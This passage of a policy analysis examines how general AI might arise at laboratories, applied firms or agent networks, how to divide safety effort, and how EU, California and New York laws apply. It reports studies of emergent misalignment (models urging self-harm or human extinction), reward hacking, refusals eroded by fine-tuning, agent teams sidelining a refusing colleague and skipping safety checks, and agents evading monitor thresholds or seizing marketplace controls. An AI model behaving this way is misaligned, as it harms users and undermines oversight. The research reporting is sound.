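| 1.5 | 1.5 | 62 days |

If only the laboratories speed up, the lag roughly doubles. If everyone speeds up equally, it falls to two months because the laboratories cover the same difference in ability in less time. A shorter lag therefore does not always mean that the followers are catching up.

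The gap shows little sign of widening so far. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew greatly between February and August, yet the best open models were still about three months behind in December. The effect may not be visible yet, because research done in August takes months to reach a public model.

Companies behind the leaders can also automate research. To train Grok 4.5, Cursor and SpaceXAI used large groups of agents to build and test practice tasks, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months to make. Companies without a strong model of their own can rent one, and Cursor still offers its customers models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

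However, agents and the experiments they propose both need chips. Cursor could not expand its training until it had access to SpaceX's computers. Companies with a great deal of computing power will therefore probably benefit most from automation, whether or not they began as laboratories. If the laboratories also kept their best models for their own research, smaller companies would fall further behind, because they would have weaker research agents as well as fewer chips.

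## Where safety effort should go under each route

Safety work can prevent harm only if it reaches whoever holds the system. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik asks whether a few developers will control how AI turns out. The answer depends on the route. If a few developers will have control, people who want a good outcome should try to influence them. If society as a whole will shape AI, institutions and non-technical thinkers matter much more.

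### Who would hold the system

| Route | Who holds the system | What they know about its risks | What would warn them | Safety work that reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated research | A few laboratories | A good deal, because they study them | Their own tests for dangerous abilities | Better methods of training and testing |
| Broadening | A software company | Mainly the risks of its first product | Customers using the product for new jobs | Shared tests, and help from whoever supplied the base model |
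| By-product | Any firm with enough data and chips | Little beyond the original job | Possibly nothing | Tools and habits that are already part of ordinary software work |
| Assembly | Nobody holds the whole network | Each owner knows about its own agents | Patterns visible only across the network | Rules and monitoring where agents connect |

The first row describes today's leading laboratories, not the many smaller AGI projects that did little safety work. Tomašev and colleagues point out that most alignment methods assume a single powerful system. If one institution builds that system, its staff can test and correct it and add safeguards before release.

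The by-product route is the hardest to prepare for, because a firm that has not noticed how general its program is has no reason to ask for help. Safety researchers could still reach such a firm through the software it already uses. For example, a popular training library could run a short set of tests of general ability on every large model, whatever its purpose. Software teams could also routinely have someone outside the project review the results.

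A company at least knows when it is broadening its product. The best time to help with safety is probably when it decides to do so, since it will already be choosing new data and tests. By then it may also have a laboratory as a partner, as Cursor did.

### Dividing effort between laboratories and applied developers

Suppose a funder has 100 units of effort to divide between laboratories and applied developers. Let *p* be the probability that dangerous general AI first appears in one of these groups, and let *h* measure how much harm effort could avert there. If returns are logarithmic, every doubling of effort adds the same benefit. The expected benefit is then

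*p*₁*h*₁ ln *x*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ ln *x*₂,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the units that go to each group. One more unit for the first group adds about *p*₁*h*₁/*x*₁. At the best split this is equal for both groups, because otherwise the funder could gain by moving a unit across. Each group's share is therefore proportional to *p* × *h*.

If applied developers have a probability of 10% and an *h* of 0.3, and laboratories have 90% and 0.1, the weights are 0.03 and 0.09, so a quarter of the effort should go to applied developers. These inputs are illustrative, like the others in the table, and the split depends heavily on them.

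| Chance that an applied developer is first | *h* for applied developers | *h* for laboratories | Share for applied developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 25% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3% |
| 3.8%, as in the race model with five serious programmes | 0.3 | 0.1 | 11% |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 56% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% |

The formula applies to everybody's combined effort, not to one funder's next grant. Suppose laboratories are nine times as likely as applied developers to be first, and already get 90 units of safety effort while applied developers get 10. If a new funder has 20 more units, the best division of all 120 is 90 for laboratories and 30 for applied developers, so the whole grant should go to applied developers.

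The example also assumes that work at a laboratory does nothing for anyone else. Many applied products run on the laboratories' models, so some of that work will carry over. Suppose each unit of laboratory work also does applied developers as much good as *s* units aimed at them directly. With the original inputs, the best share for applied developers becomes

(1 − 4*s*)/(4(1 − *s*)).

It falls from 25% to 17% if *s* is 0.1, and to 6% if *s* is 0.2. Once *s* reaches 0.25, separate work for applied developers is no longer worth funding. For a firm that trains its own model from scratch, *s* is probably close to zero, apart from any published methods it adopts. For other firms, *s* depends on how much of the protection remains after they adapt the model.

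### The case for working at the source

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes 30 widely used AI agents, nearly all of which depend on just three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. If Anthropic makes Claude safer, the improvement can reach every product that uses the new version, without anyone having to persuade each company separately. The applied companies also seem to do little of this work themselves. Only four of the 30 agents come with safety evaluations of the agent itself, and the index found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. (Some companies may run tests without publishing them.)

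This argument is strong when a company rents a model and uses it as supplied. The laboratory can correct the model for everyone and watch for misuse on its own servers. A flaw in the model would also reach everyone, which is another reason to focus safety work at the laboratory. But many companies fine-tune a model, giving it further training on their own data, and a company that has downloaded an open model can do this without the model's developer knowing.

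In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models one round of further training on harmless data. They then measured how often the models refused harmful requests, averaged over seven tests. The table shows the change in refusal rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Refusals before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
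| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Training on code made almost no difference to Qwen but left the smaller Llama refusing only 13.6% of harmful requests, so a company cannot predict how far refusals will fall from the subject of the training data alone.

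General tests can also miss the harm that matters most in a particular business. Seth and colleagues trained a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on ordinary safety tests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts designed to draw out unfair lending, the refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero. The share of answers that justified a decision by a characteristic such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The original model already did poorly on the lending prompts, and a laboratory testing it for general use might not have noticed.

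Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found less damage. They trained four small models on harmless data for five rounds and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two rounds, then less common. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began, and only the smallest model became more harmful on average. Some of the apparent harm was measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions often answered the safety questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge rated many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

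The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. Seth and colleagues stopped after one round, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues also saw safety getting worse at that point. Seth and colleagues also counted refusals, but a model that doesn't refuse can still give a harmless answer. SafeTune is a repair tool as well as a study, so its makers have an interest in showing that models need repair.

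Studies of commercial uses mostly point towards some loss of safety:

- *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports that training on 5,000 pairs of customer-support messages about bookings cut strong refusals from 42.6% to single digits. The damage was worst when the messages contained personal information.
- In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, Qwen3-32B scored 6.40 and a version fine-tuned for medicine scored 4.85.
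- *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one medical model, UltraMedical, was safer than its base, while three others were less safe.

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, which covers 100 models, concludes that fine-tuning changes a model's safety in unpredictable ways and that regulators and companies cannot safely rely on tests of the base model.

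In the allocation example, *s* is above zero but varies widely between products. Seth and colleagues note that the company doing the fine-tuning is best placed to measure the loss. But Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-intentioned developers don't realize they are releasing a less safe model.

Better tools for these developers need not take much computing time. Seth and colleagues trained a medical assistant on 8,000 consultations, which lowered its refusal rate on one test from 87.0% to 57.5%. A repair that took about four seconds raised the rate to 72.0% without harming the model's medical knowledge. Repairs need testing too, because a cruder one, applied at full strength, cut the rate to 13.5% and ruined the model's medical performance.

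### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

Even when a model has lost some of its refusals, a user still has to ask for something harmful. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered a stranger effect, now called emergent misalignment, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on code with security flaws. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity.

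*Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains that control models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did those trained on insecure code for a stated educational purpose, so flawed code alone was not the cause. One explanation is that the model treats its training data as evidence about the kind of author it is imitating. Someone who quietly gives a customer dangerous code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but a teacher who writes the same code for a security course is not.

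*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that was present before any fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been trained on bad data produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of cases. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the problem worse, so a company with small faults in many datasets may not be safer than one with a single bad dataset.

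Few companies would deliberately train a model on sabotaged code, but later studies have produced the effect by training models on incorrect advice in many fields, and by using reinforcement learning that taught models to cheat on harmless tasks. An applied team could easily do either by accident. Its support records might contain years of bad advice, or its automatic checker might reward programs that only appear to work.

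Domingues and colleagues tested how common the problem is by fine-tuning eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out questions from the subject of the training data. If the rate of a behaviour is *r* before training and *r*′ afterwards, its score is

(*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

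A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, scores 0.5, because it is half the largest possible rise. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so cleaning the data should prevent most of the harm.

The two newest models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, changed least, which is encouraging but may not mean the problem is going away. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training method altered less of it than of the other models. Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.079 on average but 0.425 for deception.

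A quick check could easily miss such changes. Many studies still use eight questions from the original experiment. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to those questions on average, even though their discrimination score was 0.18. An applied team therefore needs a broad set of tests, even if its product does only one job.

### Protection that lasts through later training

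Laboratories could make their safety work carry over better by starting it earlier in training. Developers usually do most of it after pretraining, the main stage, in which the model is trained on a huge collection of text. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites recent studies in which models that learned safe behaviour during pretraining kept it much better through later fine-tuning.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested one way to do this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text. About 1% of one model's training data consisted of added stories, articles and papers in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then asked the models to choose between two actions in situations such as designing a successor. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with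 the extra documents did so 9% of the time.

Both models then had the same standard safety training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the main training gave most of the benefit, so a laboratory would not need to retrain a model from scratch.

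These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and their answers may not match what they would do as agents. Also, only organisations that train their own base models can use the method. If the method works at full scale, it would raise *s* and strengthen the case for spending on laboratories.

### Why teams of agents can act less safely than one

An applied company can also create new risks without training anything, by combining several agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 business tasks. The teams did better at the business goals but followed the developer's ethical guidelines less closely. In the consulting tasks, if one agent refused to join a harmful plan, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Refusals explained only about a fifth of the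 difference, though. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher when the researchers excluded refusals.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, sending a patient home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of them, and treating only those 27 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

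A single agent had to make this choice itself, while in the team a manager divided the work among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

Much of the difference came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to see that it was missing patients. When they did see it, they fixed it less often, because the fault lay outside their assigned part. Across all models, the catch rate was about 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. About 84% of this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted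 for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference in this task. A laboratory therefore cannot tell from tests of a single agent how a customer's team will behave, and a good result on one team task is weak evidence of how a team will do on the next.

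Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. In the best remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and one agent took responsibility for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. Together these changes brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents and, with every model except Opus 4.6, brought the news recommender teams close to it. Any software team could copy this by changing its agents' instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so companies that use other models should check that the remedy works with those.

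### Networks that no single company controls

A safety lead needs the authority to change the whole system, and nobody has that in a network of agents from many companies. If a patchwork AGI formed there by accident, its makers would have had no chance to add safeguards beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose four layers of protection:

1. **Market design** sets the rules under which agents trade and work together. Agents operate in a controlled environment with monitored connections to the outside world. Each has an identity that no one can forge, linked to a legal owner, and puts down a deposit that it loses if it behaves maliciously. Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop activity when it becomes dangerous.
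2. **Baseline agent safety** sets standards that each agent must meet before it can join. It must resist manipulation by other agents, keep records that people can inspect, and stop when an authorised person tells it to.
3. **Monitoring and oversight** covers the network as a whole. Software watches for new groups of agents with unusual abilities, people attack the system to find its weaknesses, and trained overseers can investigate and intervene.
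4. **Regulatory mechanisms** come from outside the market. They include liability for harm that agents cause together, compulsory insurance, limits on how much computing power one group can gather, and agreements between countries.

Each of the four layers is meant to catch dangerous events that the others miss. If each missed a fifth of these events and their failures were independent, only 0.16% (0.2⁴) would get past all four, but 20% would if every layer missed the same events. Independence is doubtful when the agents and the AI systems that monitor them run on the same few models.

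Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several other difficulties. A market of agents is useful only if it can affect the real world, but every connection that lets it do so is also a way for harm to spread beyond the market. Human reviewers could not keep up with millions of transactions. Agents would also learn to stay just below any fixed alarm threshold, so the monitors would have to keep some thresholds secret.

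The time and computing power that safety checks take may be a bigger obstacle, because careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more, and insurance premiums that rise with risk. These measures would work only if customers or insurers could judge the risk of a complicated job in advance, which is often impossible.

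Most of these measures do not yet exist. Companies that run marketplaces for agents, or maintain the standards that connect them, could start with identities and shared records, because they already handle the connections. The more of the network these companies control, the more damage someone could do by taking over their controls. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful group of people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could do this.

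## Which laws would reach an applied developer

A company that has built a general system without realizing it will not look up the rules for general systems. A law can reach such a company only if it is triggered by a fact that the company already knows or that others can observe. Lawmakers can choose among five main triggers: the developer's stated purpose, the computation used in training, the system's measured ability, the company's size, and how people use the product.

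### What can trigger a rule

Stated purpose is the least useful trigger for reaching an applied developer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. The trading firm would truthfully describe that use as "trading shares".

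A rule can also cover results that a developer should have foreseen. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, bans AI systems intended to make fake nude images of real people. It also bans systems that lack reasonable safeguards if their design or abilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. Lawmakers could treat generality the same way. A firm that trained a large model on news, patents and court filings in 2026 could hardly claim that it did not expect the model to have general abilities.

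A legal trigger based on training compute works even if nobody notices that the system is general, because the firm has to plan and pay for the chips. But it also covers large weather models, and it can miss small models trained using larger ones, such as NVIDIA's small programming model.

Measured ability is the trigger closest to what the rules address, but someone has to run the tests. Revenue is easy to check but doesn't measure generality, so it is useful only alongside another trigger.

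Laws triggered by a product's use are the most likely to reach applied developers, because these developers know what their products do. Under the AI Act, a company that sells software for screening job applicants will have duties whether the software is narrow or general. Those duties concern hiring, so meeting them would not reveal that the program could also write malware. The act does not list share trading as a high-risk use. The rules for the listed uses do not apply until December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus postponed them.

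### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently do many different tasks. The definition does not depend on what the developer intended to build, so it could in principle cover a model that arose as a by-product of applied software development. The Digital Omnibus left this definition unchanged.

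To give companies something easier to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute as an indicator. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. GPT-3 would have met both criteria in 2020. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

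The Commission allows exceptions to the indicator in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold and produces text, but it is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe. Chess and weather models trained with the same compute do not meet the indicator because they do not produce language or pictures. A model that does not meet the indicator still counts as general-purpose if it is unusually general.

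A trading program that can only place orders looks much like the weather model. It might have learned a lot of chemistry and law, and the legal definition might then cover it, but a regulator would find it very hard to show from a list of trades that it had learned these things.

### Models that never leave the company

The EU AI Act places its duties on a "provider", meaning anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. The act excludes research and testing before that point. A firm that uses its model only internally may therefore never become a provider.

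The European Commission counts internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for other people, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A fund that uses the model to invest its clients' money would probably meet the first condition. A firm that trades only its own money might meet neither, and could then train a model of any size without having any of these duties.

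That is a serious gap if general-purpose AI emerges as a by-product of applied software, because the firm may have no legal reason to find out what else its system can do.

### Companies that modify somebody else's model

Most applied companies will fine-tune an existing model. Under the guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can neither find nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one in the "systemic risk" class described below.

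The company's duties then cover only its own changes, unless the original was a systemic-risk model. The company must document the modification, have a copyright policy for the new data, and publish a summary of that data. A Commission spokesperson explained the lenient threshold in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* by saying that many European businesses modify existing models and a small change should not bring the full set of obligations. The Commission expects that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

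Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's safety, though. Brief training made Seth and colleagues' medical assistant refuse far fewer harmful requests, and training that brief would almost never use close to a third of the original compute. The rule works better for its other purpose, finding companies that have added enough data to give a model substantially new abilities.

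The way the Commission counts compute also favours some training methods over others. For models below the systemic-risk class, the Commission counts only calculations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning can go into generating practice answers, so a firm could do a good deal of this training before it reached the threshold.

### The systemic-risk threshold

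A second set of duties applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those as capable as the most advanced models. Under the act, a model is presumed to be in this group if its total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. This is often before training begins, because companies plan their use of chips in advance. Safeguards do not exempt a model from the classification, but the provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. An applied company might well win that argument, because the leading laboratories keep progressing and a model just above 10²⁵ FLOP may be far behind theirs.

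The Commission can also put a smaller model in the class if its abilities or impact are equivalent. This would be the obvious way to deal with an unusually capable by-product, but the Commission would have to know it existed.

In distillation, a small model learns from a larger model's outputs. The guidelines don't count the compute used to train the larger model, so the small one may stay below the threshold. They do count the compute used to generate private training data. If a firm generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100.

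The threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

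### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much higher threshold. It applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that a frontier developer is a company that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, is above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

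The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) can reach a firm that does not release its model, because the law does not depend on placing a model on the market. It defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from internal use.

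Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), every frontier developer that makes a model available to others must publish a report with the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. A trading firm that used its model only internally would not have to publish one.

The law's definition of a foundation model could exclude a general model that was a by-product of applied work. The model must have learned from a broad data set, be adaptable to many tasks, and be "designed for generality of output". A trading firm could argue that it designed its model for trading and that the generality was accidental. A court might answer that anyone who trains a model to continue any text has designed it for general output. The firm's argument would be stronger if the program could only place orders.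 The EU definition depends on what the model can do, so it doesn't have this loophole.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. Lawmakers then adopted California's definition of the models and replaced the cost test with its $500 million revenue test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

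The change affects applied companies. A rich trading firm becomes a large developer as soon as it trains one frontier model, even if AI is a tiny part of its business. A start-up that spends $1 billion of investors' money on training does not count as a large developer if it sells very little.

New York also chose an unusual regulator, its Department of Financial Services, to write detailed rules and enforce the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it may be better placed than most AI regulators to notice a large model inside a financial company.

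Both state laws face some political risk. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### The trading firm under all three laws

Suppose the trading firm manages money for European clients, has offices in California and New York, and earns $2 billion a year. It downloads an open-weight model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token and learned from 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb gives the training compute as

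compute = 6 × parameters × tokens,

so the original model took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a third of that is 9.6 × 10²³. The firm first fine-tunes the model on 20 billion tokens of company filings. It later trains the model much more heavily, and then builds its own.

| Step | The firm's compute (FLOP) | EU AI Act | California, and New York from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the open model on 20 billion tokens | 3.8 × 10²¹ | No duties as a model provider | Not covered |
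| Trains the open model on 6 trillion more tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Provider of the modified model | Not covered |
| Builds a model that reads market data and only places orders | 10²⁴ | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Builds a language model with 20 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens | 9.6 × 10²³ | Provider of a general-purpose model | Not covered |
| Builds one with 150 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Systemic-risk duties as well | Not covered |
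| Builds one with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Systemic-risk duties as well | Large frontier developer |

The trading firm's first fine-tuning would have to be 250 times as large to make the firm a model provider. The firm could also go straight from that fine-tuning to selling a very broad product, because the model it downloaded was already general. The company that trained the open model would have the duties of a model provider, while the trading firm would have only those that apply to its product.

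The American laws start to apply only at the last step, which takes about 125 times as much compute as the firm's first language model. A firm that lightly fine-tuned an open model would not fall under California's law, even if training the open model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, because the law counts a firm as a frontier developer only if the firm itself uses, or intends to use, that much compute.

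If the firm in the example traded only its own money, every entry in the EU column might become "not covered". If its revenue were $400 million, it would still be a frontier developer at the last step, but not a large one. With a purely internal model, it would then have few duties in either state.

### Proposals to permit tools and restrict general systems

The EU, California and New York let companies build general systems, subject to legal duties. Other proposals would stop companies from building the most powerful ones. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would leave tools like AlphaFold largely unrestricted because, though extremely capable, they are narrow and passive.

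The more of the three properties a system has, the stricter the rules would be. A system strong in one would need little or no approval, while a system strong in all three would need advance approval and strong evidence of safety. Its developers would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had been careful. All systems would be subject to a hard cap of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running. The second limit equals about 100,000 typical recent chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second.

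An automated trading program is hard to classify under this scheme. It is highly autonomous and very good at its job, so its class depends on how general it is. The firm would register it as narrow in good faith. If it later became general, it should move to the strictest class, but only a test of its breadth would show this. The compute cap applies whether or not anyone notices the change, but even the firm's largest model in the table uses only about an eighth of the permitted amount.

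The usual objection to tool-only rules is that narrow products may broaden, since customers want software that does more and acts by itself. Suppose a regulator approves a product that can do 5 of 100 unrelated tasks, and the company releases a new version every month that adds two more. No release looks like a major change, yet after two years the product can do 53. A regulator would have to compare each version with the one it approved, and decide in advance how broad the product can become before its approval lapses.

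It is harder to decide whether a rule requiring narrow AI should apply to the product or to the underlying model. If it applies to the product, a translation service that runs on a general model counts as a tool, and the general model still exists. If it applies to the model, it would restrict most of the widely used AI agents, since they run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Aguirre's scheme can handle this better than a simple ban on general models because its criteria also include autonomy and intelligence. It would still need separate rules for a model and for the products that other companies build on it.

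### Amodei's plan for the frontier laboratories

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a different approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants legislation that would require frontier laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and host independent evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

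Aguirre's plan would restrict a kind of system, whoever builds it. Amodei's plan targets a small group of companies that already know they are building general AI. This narrower scope makes Amodei's plan much easier to enforce, and the plan suits a world in which dedicated programmes build AGI first. It would do little about a trading firm that built AGI by accident, because no evaluator would be working there.

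*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would protect established companies from competition. This criticism would be stronger if lawmakers extended the same duties to smaller developers, because rules limited to the frontier would spare most applied companies the cost of compliance.

The waiting period could help companies outside the rules catch up. If the laboratories stopped all progress for 90 days while everyone else continued, the best open models would make up almost all of their three-month lag. The real effect would be smaller, because laboratories could do other research during the wait. Lawmakers could limit this advantage by applying the rules to any company whose model reaches the same level of ability, including one that began with a trading program or a code editor.
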